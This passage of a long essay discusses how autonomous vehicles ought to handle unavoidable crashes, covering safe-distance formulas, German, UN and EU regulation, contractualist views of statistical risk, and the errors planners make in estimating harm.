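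The system may have to swerve if the lane it would enter is empty, because the United Nations regulation requires it to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. Braking is the default under this regulation, but the system can steer when doing so endangers nobody else.

The regulation applies only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so it doesn't govern the example. A braking rule is easiest to adopt on a motorway because almost everyone there is enclosed in a vehicle. Hölzer expects such rules to shape those for more fully automated vehicles, and points out that asking a human driver to take over moments before a crash would be pointless anyway.

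### A formula for keeping a safe distance

Leaving enough room to stop is much safer than relying on late braking. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical version of a careful driver's duties. Under its rules, a vehicle should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way when another driver fails to yield. It should take care where its view is limited, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

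The best-known part of the model gives the smallest safe distance, d, between a vehicle and the one in front:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the rear vehicle's speed and v₂ is the front vehicle's. The response time, ρ, is how long the rear vehicle takes to start braking, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The rear vehicle then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front vehicle brakes at a rate of at most B. The first two terms give the distance the rear vehicle covers before it responds. The formula then adds the rear vehicle's braking distance and subtracts the front vehicle's. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

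Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second. With a response time of half a second, a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 4 for the rear vehicle and 8 for the front one, the safe distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

Whenever the gap becomes smaller than the safe distance, the vehicle must start braking within its response time. It does not need to calculate a harm score or a probability, and investigators can check afterwards whether it kept the safe distance. This gives the model the transparency that Goodall wanted from risk management and that learned policies lack.

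The safe distance depends on the braking values chosen for the formula. If the rear vehicle can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls from 40.4 to 22 metres. A larger B, the assumed maximum braking of the car in front, lengthens the gap. This protects people better if that car brakes hard, but it takes up more road and encourages other drivers to cut in. Mobileye's researchers leave these values to regulators, who would have to decide how much braking it is reasonable to prepare for. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics find the model's assumptions about other road users too simple for mixed traffic.

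If everyone followed the model and its assumptions held, the kinds of collisions it covers would not happen. But not everyone will follow it, and a pedestrian can still step out too late for any vehicle to stop. The model mainly ensures that the autonomous vehicle does not cause a crash.

### Duties of care in exceptional situations

Christian Gerdes, an engineer who helped develop the priority scheme that Goodall criticised, later addressed those remaining crashes with colleagues at Stanford and Ford. He accepted that manufacturers who used Mobileye's model were not programming trolley cases, but pointed out that their vehicles would still respond in some way if such a case arose.

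The project began with Ford's company policy of always following the law. The researchers asked whether the policy applied to autonomous vehicles and when, if ever, a vehicle could ethically break a traffic rule. They looked to traffic codes, appeal court decisions and the instructions that judges give to juries. These sources impose a duty of care towards other road users. Drivers meet it by obeying the traffic rules, unless they have to break one to avoid a collision. For example, a car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if nobody is coming the other way.

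If everyone met this duty, most conflicts would not arise. When another person breaches it, say by running a red light, the vehicle still owes that person care and should do everything physically possible to avoid hitting them, short of breaching its duty to a third person. In the brake-or-swerve example, the vehicle may brake, steer within its lane or use an empty lane, but may not swerve into the cyclist.

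Gerdes's principle resembles Hübner and White's protection for uninvolved people, with legal duties determining who counts as uninvolved. It is also more lenient about fault than the Munich planner, which gives less weight to a pedestrian who crossed illegally. The vehicle still owes that pedestrian full care, but it may not injure the cyclist to protect the pedestrian. It doesn't have to judge how blameworthy the pedestrian is, so it treats someone who was careless the same as someone running from an attacker.

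The duty of care is harder to apply without considering probability. A 10 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist would surely breach it, but a one-in-a-million chance would not, since every overtaking car creates some risk. American courts sometimes explain the difference with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a person is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. That product is very close to the Munich planner's definition of risk. The duty of care may still forbid shifting a serious danger onto someone else, but deciding which dangers are serious requires much of the same calculation.

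The principle also does not resolve cases in which a vehicle owes the same duty to everyone it might hit. If its brakes fail as it approaches two groups of pedestrians who are all crossing legally, it breaches its duty to one group or the other. Staying in lane would be a simple rule, but the duty of care provides no reason to kill the group in that lane rather than the other.

### What Germany decided

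In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated and connected driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, chaired it. For unavoidable crashes, the commission prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, though it thought general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It added that people who help create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't.

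These rules are hard to combine, and the commission's members disagreed about the reasons for them. They drew on a constitutional court ruling about hijacked planes, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save others because that would treat the passengers as mere instruments. They also observed that when engineers write a vehicle's software, nobody knows who the victims will be. Programming that reduces everyone's risk equally is therefore in the interest of everyone, including those who later die.

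The commission refused to conclude from this that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. However, it thought that minimising the number of victims might be permissible when several people are already in immediate danger, though it recorded that its experts disagreed. The hijacked plane is a poor model for most crashes because shooting it down is certain to kill the passengers, while a swerve usually puts someone at risk of injury.

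The Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 turned part of this into law. It requires every autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system with three features:

- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh people by personal characteristics.

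Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another, so the Act neither forbids nor requires a vehicle to steer towards a smaller group. A 2022 decree added that the vehicle must not put its occupants' protection ahead of other people's. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule" because it was a response to a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

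The Act is clearer about obeying traffic law. A vehicle that could continue only by breaking the law must enter a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping safely. A human supervisor can then approve another manoeuvre, such as driving around a delivery van that blocks the lane. This can resolve the deadlock that Goodall feared for software with strict rules, but only when there is time to consult the supervisor.

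Hölzer argues that the Act and Regulation 157 lead to the same behavior, since a vehicle can't reduce harm by swerving unless it can foresee the result. That reading is reasonable while predictions are poor. But the Act's three duties don't make braking the default, and a planner that swerved based on good estimates could satisfy them equally well.

### The law in late 2026

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and that manufacturers must demonstrate that it complies with traffic rules. The rules are not yet in force. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object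 to the new regulation. It will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Bennett Jones, describes two sets of rules. The first, UN Regulation 185, is awaiting objections. The second, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries such as Canada and the United States, which have to write it into their own law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, notes that a country can also decline to adopt a technical regulation if it explains why.

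Both sets of rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that the vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, rather than pass a fixed list of tests. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls this driver a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. The standard fits the case for braking, since a careful driver keeps their distance and slows down in good time. But it can't alone determine whether the vehicle should swerve, because two careful drivers might react differently to the same pedestrian.

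Britain uses almost the same standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim to make autonomous vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had earlier consulted on this standard and two others: as safe as a driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the last standard is lower than it may sound. Some respondents thought all three standards were too low, and the consultation also raised the question of whether risk would be distributed fairly. In 2025, the government said it intended to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

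The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), already in force, requires automated vehicles to drive at safe speeds, keep appropriate distances and obey the traffic rules of the country they are in. In an emergency, a vehicle must brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise risks to its occupants and other people. It may not weigh people by personal characteristics or prioritise its occupants over people outside, and it should take account of how vulnerable road users are. The regulation does not specify what a vehicle should do when obeying traffic law, reducing harm and protecting vulnerable road users conflict.

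Manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under these rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These cars may drive no faster than 30 kilometres per hour and must avoid all collisions with people or objects in their path. At that speed, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in a little over 4 metres. A car park is one of the few places where a vehicle can nearly meet the braking view's ideal of always being able to stop.

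### Rules written for people

Words such as "safe", "appropriate" and "careful" work reasonably well for human drivers, because a driver interprets them on the road and a court can decide after a crash whether the driver got it wrong. A planner needs an exact distance in metres before the car sets off, so the manufacturer must choose one if the law doesn't specify it.

In *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, Not to Humans* (2025), Leon Sütfeld, Jamie Bronson and Lando Kirchmair find a tension between the general terms of German and European law and the way vehicles choose trajectories. They write that developers would have to test their algorithms at length against "a precise definition of what constitutes ethically acceptable behavior". Hölzer, who quotes this, observes that nobody has found such a definition.

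The German duty to "avoid and reduce harm" leaves much open. One manufacturer could count every injury equally, another could give deaths ten times the weight of other injuries, and a third could always brake. All three could plausibly claim to comply, and the public might never learn which method the vehicles on its streets used. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe is also concerned that competition could push manufacturers away from what is best for everyone, because buyers may prefer vehicles that protect them first. Governments may therefore need to standardise the ethical choices in vehicle design.

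This is a serious problem for the idea that a vehicle can simply follow the law. Regulators could set the missing numbers in Mobileye's formula, or set a probability threshold for causing a second collision. But precise rules can become outdated as sensors and brakes improve, and an overly rigid rule could prevent a safer design. Paulo and Kirchmair sensibly want regulators to constrain companies' self-interest while leaving them enough freedom to find good technical solutions, but someone would still have to choose the numbers.

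### Risk before anyone brakes

A braking rule governs only the last few seconds before a crash. By then, the vehicle has already set its speed, its position in the lane and its distance from other people, all of which strongly affect who is in danger. Chen and colleagues credit this point to Patrick Lin.

The car that hit a pedestrian at 5 metres per second was travelling at 13 metres per second when it began to brake. At 11, it would have stopped more than a metre short of the pedestrian. Both speeds are legal where the limit is 50 kilometres per hour, and the car follows the same braking rule at both. The slower speed puts the pedestrian in less danger but adds about 14 seconds per kilometre to the passenger's journey.

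Supporters can reply that traffic law already covers much of this. German drivers must be able to stop within the distance they can see, and must leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in town. They must also slow down and be ready to brake around children and older people. This last duty takes account of age, while the accident-avoidance system is not allowed to do so in an unavoidable crash. The two rules are compatible because extra care around a child makes the child safer without selecting someone else as a victim.

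Such rules still leave the planner a wide choice. A child hidden behind a parked van may run out well before the end of the stretch of road that looks clear. Mobileye's model makes a reasonable assumption about how fast a hidden pedestrian might move, and a higher assumed speed makes the vehicle slow down more. Regulators' tests can miss this kind of caution. Two driver models used as benchmarks for Regulation 157 do nothing until they recognise a danger and then brake fully, which leaves out a good driver's habit of easing off beforehand.

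Official safety measures can also fail to show who benefits. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the overall level of risk compared with a similar manually driven vehicle. A fleet could pass that test by making its passengers much safer, even if it made cyclists slightly less safe. Hölzer himself warns that a system designed to minimise crashes may shift danger from people in vehicles to vulnerable road users, and a braking default would not correct this.

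A legislature could go further and set a maximum speed for passing parked vans or a minimum distance from a crowded pavement, and the vehicle would then only have to follow these rules. But legislators would first have to decide, without an existing rule to rely on, how much to delay passengers for pedestrians' safety.

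## Whether many small risks amount to a choice between lives

When a legislator sets a minimum passing distance, or an engineer chooses one because no law specifies it, the choice changes each cyclist's risk by a tiny amount. Over enough trips, it also changes how many cyclists die, although neither the legislator nor the engineer decides that a particular cyclist will die.

### The statistical trolley

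*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) discusses what researchers call statistical trolleys. These are driving policies whose small risks, added up over very many trips, determine how many people in each group are hurt. A bull bar, the metal frame some owners fit to the front of a car, has a similar effect. It protects the car but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian, even though the owner hasn't chosen a victim.

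Suppose a manufacturer sets its vehicles to drive slightly further from trucks and closer to cyclists. Each pass lowers the occupant's risk of death by 1 in 100 million and raises the cyclist's by the same amount. (These figures are invented.) Over a billion passes, the setting moves ten expected deaths from occupants to cyclists. If the passes are independent, the chance that it causes no cyclist deaths is about 1 in 22,000. If each ride included one such pass, Waymo's California fleet would take about 55 years to make a billion passes at its September 2026 rate of rides. A fleet a hundred times as large would take less than seven months.

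Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, give an example in which the totals are also equal.

| Driver | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Minimising expected deaths rules out the conventional cars but gives no reason to prefer either of the two programs. Awad and colleagues leave that choice open. They think surveys about ordinary trolley cases don't settle it but are a useful starting point for experiments that might.

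If the totals differ, the calculation favours one group over the other. Suppose the new lane position lowers the occupant's risk by 1.2 in 100 million instead of 1 in 100 million. Over a billion passes, it prevents 12 expected deaths among occupants and causes 10 among cyclists, so minimising expected deaths selects it. A defender of trolley cases can say that the manufacturer has traded ten cyclists' lives for twelve occupants' lives, the sort of choice the calculation was meant to avoid.

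### How a risk differs from a certain death

Foot's tram driver can see the man on the narrow track, but the manufacturer can't name any of the ten cyclists, and perhaps nobody ever will. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Hansson (2004) imagines 1,000 people exposed to a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia from 1 to 1.5 per cent. About 15 fall ill, though about 10 would have anyway, and no doctor can tell which five cases the chemical caused. The extra cyclist deaths would be just as hard to identify, because some cyclists would die beside cars whatever the lane position. If 1,000 would have died anyway, even the total might not reveal ten more, because it typically varies by about 30 through chance alone.

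Hansson doubts that this anonymity matters morally. Societies spend far more on rescuing trapped miners than on preventing an equal number of deaths, but the suffering seems the same, so he finds the difference in treatment hard to defend.

A more promising difference is that everyone may gain from the policy, whereas the man on Foot's track gains nothing when the driver steers towards him. Someone who both cycles and rides in these vehicles gets some of both the protection and the danger. If each person's share of the riding equalled their share of the cycling, the lane position that saves 12 people and kills 10 would lower everyone's chance of dying.

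The outcome is also unknown when the manufacturer chooses. On any single pass, almost certainly nobody dies. Even over a billion passes, if the crashes are independent, there is about a 30 per cent chance that the new position will cause more deaths than it prevents.

### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

These differences matter a great deal in contractualism, a moral theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It holds that an act is right if it follows a principle that no single person could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, and many small complaints can't add up to outweigh a large one, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh a death.

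Contractualists disagree about how to measure a complaint when the outcome is uncertain. Some judge a policy by each person's prospects beforehand (the *ex ante* view), so that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death gives someone a thousandth of the complaint they would have against certain death. Others judge it by who ends up hurt (the *ex post* view). On this view, if somebody will almost certainly die, that person has a full-strength complaint, even though nobody yet knows who they are.

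The philosopher Johann Frick defended judging by prospects in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his main example, as described in Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, with one leg paralysed | 0 |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying | 1,000 |
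| 3 | 1,000 children, already identified, die and the rest stay healthy | 1,000 |

Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. He begins with a single child, whom Rüger calls Ann. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 2 gives Ann an expected 9.99 and vaccine 1 gives her 8. Someone who cared only about Ann would therefore choose vaccine 2, and the same is true for every other child. If a child dies after receiving vaccine 2, the doctors can still say that, given what they knew at the time, they chose what was best for that child. They can't say this about the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 is certain to fail.

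Scharding (2021) points out in *Contractualism and risk preferences* that people differ in the risks they are willing to take, so a cautious child's parents might still reject vaccine 2. But many people will share Frick's sense that vaccine 3 is worse, which is a difficulty for the expected-harm view because vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected harm with Rüger's values. A supporter of that view who says that the lane position is acceptable because risk differs from certain death relies on a difference that their own formula leaves out.

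Rüger thinks that Frick makes too much depend on ignorance. In his counterexample, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the only weak one. The villain will either shoot at her box and kill her, or shoot at the other 25 and permanently disfigure the hostages inside, leaving each with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. A contractualist has to save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On Frick's view, you should then let the person in the weak box die, even though the only difference is that nobody can see who it is.

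*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes avoiding this problem by discounting a complaint only for objective risk, not for the decision-maker's ignorance. Somebody is already in the weak box, so their complaint keeps its full strength. This would matter for driving software, because many of its probabilities reflect what the sensors have missed. For example, a planner may put the chance that a child is behind a parked van at 10 per cent, but the child is either there or not.

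### People who only bear the risk

Frick's argument about Ann works because vaccine 2 is the best choice for every child. In an example from *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025), one group gets all the benefits and another gets only the danger. Planes occasionally drop debris, and ten million people who never fly live under the flight paths. Each has a one in a million chance of a severe injury over their lifetime. One of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses an arm.

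The lane position can have the same numbers. If ten million cyclists share the billion passes equally, the vehicles pass each one 100 times and add one in a million to each cyclist's risk of death. A cyclist who never rides in the vehicles is in Jeb's position.

Judging risks by their outcomes would seem to ban air travel, since somebody will almost certainly be severely injured and no passenger loses as much by staying at home. The same reasoning would ban much road traffic. Judging by prospects allows people to fly, because a one in a million chance of injury is a smaller burden than giving up air travel. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as a dilemma, since it is unclear how judging only by prospects differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

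Frick's view can give a different verdict from counting lives. Suppose that 20 million people share the rides equally, one to a vehicle. The lane position that saves 12 occupants lowers each rider's risk by 0.6 in a million and raises each cyclist's by 1 in a million. If no rider cycles, each cyclist has a stronger complaint than any rider, and Frick's view rejects the lane position even though it saves two lives on balance. If only 10 million people shared the rides, each rider's risk would fall by 1.2 in a million, and his view would accept it. It seems odd that a cyclist's protection should depend on how many people use driverless taxis.

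Frick admits that his view can go too far. He imagines a trapped miner, Jones, whose rescue would cost as much as safety work that cuts the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3 to 1 per cent. The safety work would save two expected lives, but none of the 100 has a complaint as strong as Jones's, so Frick would rescue Jones. If there were 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 expected lives, and Frick thinks that at some number like this the safety work should come first. He therefore counts total loss of life as a separate consideration. Rüger objects that a theory has too many free parameters if its defenders can turn to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

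Compensation is another problem for judging by prospects. Full compensation for Jeb's injury would be $500,000. Before the injury, a one-in-a-million chance of receiving it is worth 50 cents to him, so on Frick's view he would have no complaint if everyone under the flight path got 50 cents and the injured got nothing more. Endörfer calls this callous. If people like Jeb were fully compensated, judging by outcomes could also permit air travel. A manufacturer could likewise promise to compensate every cyclist its vehicles injure, but that would not help the ten who die.

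### The Moral Difference Argument

Keeling uses the name Moral Difference Argument for the claim that trolley cases differ too much from real crashes to be useful. In the simple version of the argument, trolley cases leave out relevant facts, such as who caused the danger and whether a manufacturer has a special duty to its passengers. Keeling replies that these omissions only make trolley cases incomplete. If it matters whether a vehicle kills someone or lets them die, it still matters when somebody is also to blame for the danger.

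The stronger version concerns risk. Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about risk is a different kind of thing from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies with the standard model of risky decisions. The vehicle considers several ways the world might be, for example one in which a pedestrian steps out and one in which she doesn't. It has a probability, p, for each, and a utility, u, for how good or bad the outcome of an action would be. It then chooses the action with the highest

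expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

The probabilities come from the vehicle's sensors and predictions. Keeling wants to use trolley cases to help set the utilities, for instance by showing whether a death the vehicle causes is worse than one it allows. The vehicle needs utilities whether or not the outcomes are certain, so risk doesn't make trolley cases irrelevant.

Keeling's argument is a good answer to anyone who hopes that probabilities will remove the moral questions. But he also says that the utility function should track the same properties with and without risk, and Frick's vaccine example suggests otherwise. Vaccine 2 gives every child a good chance of survival, while vaccine 3 gives 1,000 of them none. Keeling could assign a utility to having that chance, because he defines outcomes broadly enough to include facts about how an action was done. He would still need cases with probabilities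 to find out how large that utility should be, because a case in which every outcome is known can't show how much a chance is worth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a traditional division of labour much like Keeling's, in which moral philosophers assess cases with known outcomes and decision theorists then factor in the probabilities without any further moral judgement. The entry calls this division problematic.

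### Attitudes to risk

Multiplying each harm by its probability and adding the results is a further moral choice, even for someone who thinks that only outcomes matter. In the choice that Krügel and Uhl describe, between a one-half chance of one death and a one-third chance of two, three rules that consider only deaths and their probabilities give different scores.

| What the rule minimises | One-half chance of one death | One-third chance of two deaths | Better option |
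|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.50 | 0.67 | One death |
| Chance that anyone dies | 0.50 | 0.33 | Two deaths |
| Expected square of the number of deaths | 0.50 | 1.33 | One death |

Squaring the number of deaths gives extra weight to catastrophes. Suppose one version of a fleet's software causes about 12 deaths a year in separate crashes. Another normally causes none, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of a fault that kills 1,000 people in a day. Minimising expected deaths favours the second version, which has 10 expected deaths a year. A consequentialist who is averse to catastrophes could reasonably choose the first.

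The best argument for ignoring risk aversion comes from cases where many choices are made together. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, Thoma (2021) imagines an automated rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three. She thinks that choosing the certain rescue is neither immoral nor irrational, although the gamble saves 1.5 people on average. But if a designer has to settle 100 independent choices of this kind at once, always choosing the certain rescue looks unreasonable, because always gambling saves 150 people on average instead of 100, with a less than 0.5 per cent chance of saving fewer than 100.

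Human drivers decide separately, so nobody used to face this compound choice. A fleet's designer does, and Thoma thinks that maximising expected value is usually right for someone in that position. If designers instead treat the vehicle as a stand-in for its user, caution in a single case may be justified. She doesn't think it is obvious which perspective designers should take, but she shows that they can't always satisfy both.

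Her calculation depends on the 100 gambles being independent. If a single coin toss decided them all, the chance of saving nobody would be 50 per cent, and playing safe would look sensible again. Vehicles in a fleet share software, so one fault can affect thousands of them on the same day. The argument from large numbers therefore supports minimising expected harm for separate crashes but not for shared faults.

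Over 100 billion passes, the chance that the new lane position kills more people than it saves falls from about 30 per cent to about 1 in 100,000. By then it is also practically certain to have killed hundreds of cyclists. A developer who relies on large numbers to guarantee a net saving of lives therefore can't avoid a trolley case by treating the deaths as mere possibilities.

### When a risk is permissible

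Expected utility doesn't account for who bears a risk and who benefits. *Risk Ethics* notes that it makes no moral distinction between accepting a serious danger for one's own advantage and exposing someone else to the same danger for one's own advantage. A passenger who asks a vehicle to hurry both accepts a risk and imposes one on others in order to arrive sooner.

Hansson argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. Exposing someone may be permissible if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Cyclists might accept some danger from delivery vans, for example, because they also receive deliveries. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) begins the analysis by identifying who is exposed, who benefits and who decides. For the lane position, the passenger is exposed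 and benefits, and the manufacturer benefits and decides. A cyclist who never uses the vehicles is exposed, and may neither benefit nor have a say.

A right against all risk would make ordinary life impossible if nothing could override it. Fried (2012) makes a similar objection to contractualists in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, arguing that their alternatives to adding up harms work only in a handful of odd cases and would rule out all action if applied to everyday conduct. Hansson's exception avoids this problem, but it depends heavily on what counts as "fair".

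Cyclists are safer under both of Awad and colleagues' programs than with conventional cars. Program B reduces cyclists' deaths from 20 to 19 and passengers' deaths from 80 to 1. Almost any sufficiently safe vehicle will meet the condition that cyclists gain if it is compared with human drivers. But compared with program A, program B results in 14 more cyclists' deaths and 14 fewer passengers' deaths. Hansson's requirement of fairness gives cyclists a reason to reject program B, but it doesn't specify how equal the gains must be.

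Morgan-Knapp (2015), in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, suggests that people who stand to lose could demand standards that protect them and a share of the benefits. A city could require autonomous vehicles to slow down beside cyclists, or tax rides in them to build separate cycle lanes. Either measure would give cyclists who never use the vehicles something in return for the risk, and might remove much of it.

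### From a fleet's deaths to a single crash

The statistical trolley is arithmetically sound if the estimates are right. A manufacturer that programs a large fleet to drive closer to cyclists can foresee that more cyclists will die, and it owes them a justification even though it never chose which ones. It could justify the change by counting every death equally, but it would then already be taking a position on whether ten deaths are acceptable if they prevent twelve others.

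This doesn't mean the manufacturer has settled a trolley case. Frick requires each action that carries out a policy to be justifiable when someone performs it. The lane position can plausibly meet this test, because no single pass adds more than 1 in 100 million to a cyclist's risk. A policy of swerving into one pedestrian whenever that would save five might also lower everyone's risk when engineers write it. But carrying it out means steering at a particular person who will almost certainly die and can no longer expect to gain from the policy.

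To show that the two policies are morally alike, a critic would have to show that only the eventual deaths matter, not the chances people had. Rüger's glass boxes give some support to that position, while Frick's vaccines count against it. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm in every case must either defend steering at the one pedestrian or say how large a risk to one person has to be before lower expected harm overall no longer justifies it. The brake-or-swerve example, in which the cyclist has a 10 per cent chance of a collision, falls somewhere between the two policies, and none of these arguments settles which one it should be treated like.

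## Whether a vehicle can estimate harm well enough

The cyclist's 10 per cent chance of a collision is an estimate, and at 9 per cent a planner that minimised expected harm would swerve instead of braking. Many errors do not change the planner's choice, though. In the overtaking example, staying behind the cyclist scored 14 and passing wide scored 90, so a planner could overestimate the harm of staying behind sixfold and still choose correctly. Errors matter much more when the options have similar scores, or when the planner leaves somebody out.

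### Where the errors come from

A person the sensors miss adds nothing to the score of any trajectory, even one that leads straight into them. Misclassifying someone can be almost as bad, because the software uses the label to predict how they will move and how badly a collision would hurt them. Chen and colleagues describe a vehicle nearing a crossing at night that can't determine whether a half-hidden object is a pedestrian. Suppose it estimates the chance at 40 per cent. If the planner uses only the most likely label, the vehicle will drive on as if nobody were there. If the planner includes both possibilities, the chance of hitting a pedestrian easily outweighs a few lost seconds, and the vehicle slows down.

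Counting people can be harder than detecting them, since tinted windows hide passengers and people in a group hide each other. The Munich harm formula uses masses and speeds, which are much the same for a minibus with one person as with twelve. In the brake-or-swerve example, a 5 per cent chance of a minor injury to a driver behind added 0.0025 to the expected harm of braking. If that vehicle held twelve people, the same risk to each would add 0.03, and the expected harm would be 0.090 for braking and 0.062 for swerving. Crash records are little help in checking such counts because, as Waymo explains on its safety page, the federal reports give the worst injury in each crash but not how many people were hurt.

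A single bell-shaped curve can represent the future position of a cyclist riding steadily, but not that of a pedestrian at the kerb who will either wait or cross. Averaging the two outcomes gives the highest probability to a position between them, where the pedestrian is least likely to be. The pedestrian's choice may also depend on whether the vehicle slows down, so the planner has to account for the vehicle's next move when predicting it.

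The harm score treats a collision as a single impact. Waymo calls the change in speed one of the most important predictors of injury when vehicles collide, but a pedestrian may also hit the road, go under a wheel or land in front of another car. Age also affects how badly people are hurt, but the Munich planner's designers left it out on purpose, so their score is probably too low for many older pedestrians. Correcting it would mean letting the vehicle treat people differently because of their age.

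Simulation adds further errors. In the Munich tests, the simulated traffic never reacts, which makes merging look more dangerous than it is. Developers can program the simulated drivers to react, but this requires a model of how people drive, and errors in that model affect the results. If the simulated drivers yield more readily than real ones, a policy trained among them will learn to cut in.

A planner that picks the trajectory with the lowest estimated harm tends to pick one whose harm it has underestimated, an effect decision theorists call the optimiser's curse. If 25 candidate trajectories are equally dangerous and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error, the estimate for the chosen trajectory will on average be about two standard deviations too low. The effect would be smaller in a real vehicle, because neighbouring trajectories usually share much of their error, but it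 is still a reason to distrust small differences in estimated harm.

### Too few injuries to count

Developers who compare whole policies in simulation have trouble with small numbers, because serious injuries are so rare. Suppose one policy seriously injures somebody in one run per million, and another in two runs per million. A developer tries each policy a million times. If the average number of injuries is m, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

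P(k) = mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!

The Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of rare, independent events, gives the safer policy a 37 per cent chance of injuring nobody and the more dangerous one a 14 per cent chance. The more dangerous policy has an 18 per cent chance of injuring fewer people in the test, and there is a 21 per cent chance of a tie. The developer would therefore fail to identify the safer policy about two times in five, after two million runs in total. With 100 million runs of each policy, the expected counts would be 100 and 200, and a mistake would be practically impossible.

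If a child runs out in one trip in 100,000, developers can save time by simulating only those trips and dividing the injury rate by 100,000. But that frequency has to be estimated from real traffic, where the event is rare, and any error in it carries over to the result.

Test driving is even slower than simulation. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Kalra and Paddock found that a fleet might have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show statistically how its safety compares with that of human drivers.

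### Replaying fatal crashes

One way to address the shortage is to reconstruct crashes between human drivers. Waymo's researchers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

Software that doesn't drink or speed will avoid many fatal crashes simply by driving normally, so the 82 per cent is better evidence of how it handles danger than the perfect score is. But researchers who start from human crashes will miss situations that people handle easily but the software gets wrong.

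Waymo (2022) later released two papers on comparing its software with human drivers, one about how quickly people respond when a crash is imminent. The company's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), is never drunk, tired or distracted, so it is much harder to beat than the average driver. Waymo can use it to replay a particular crash but not to compare crash rates, since nobody knows how many miles people drive in that ideal state.

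### Waymo's record on real roads

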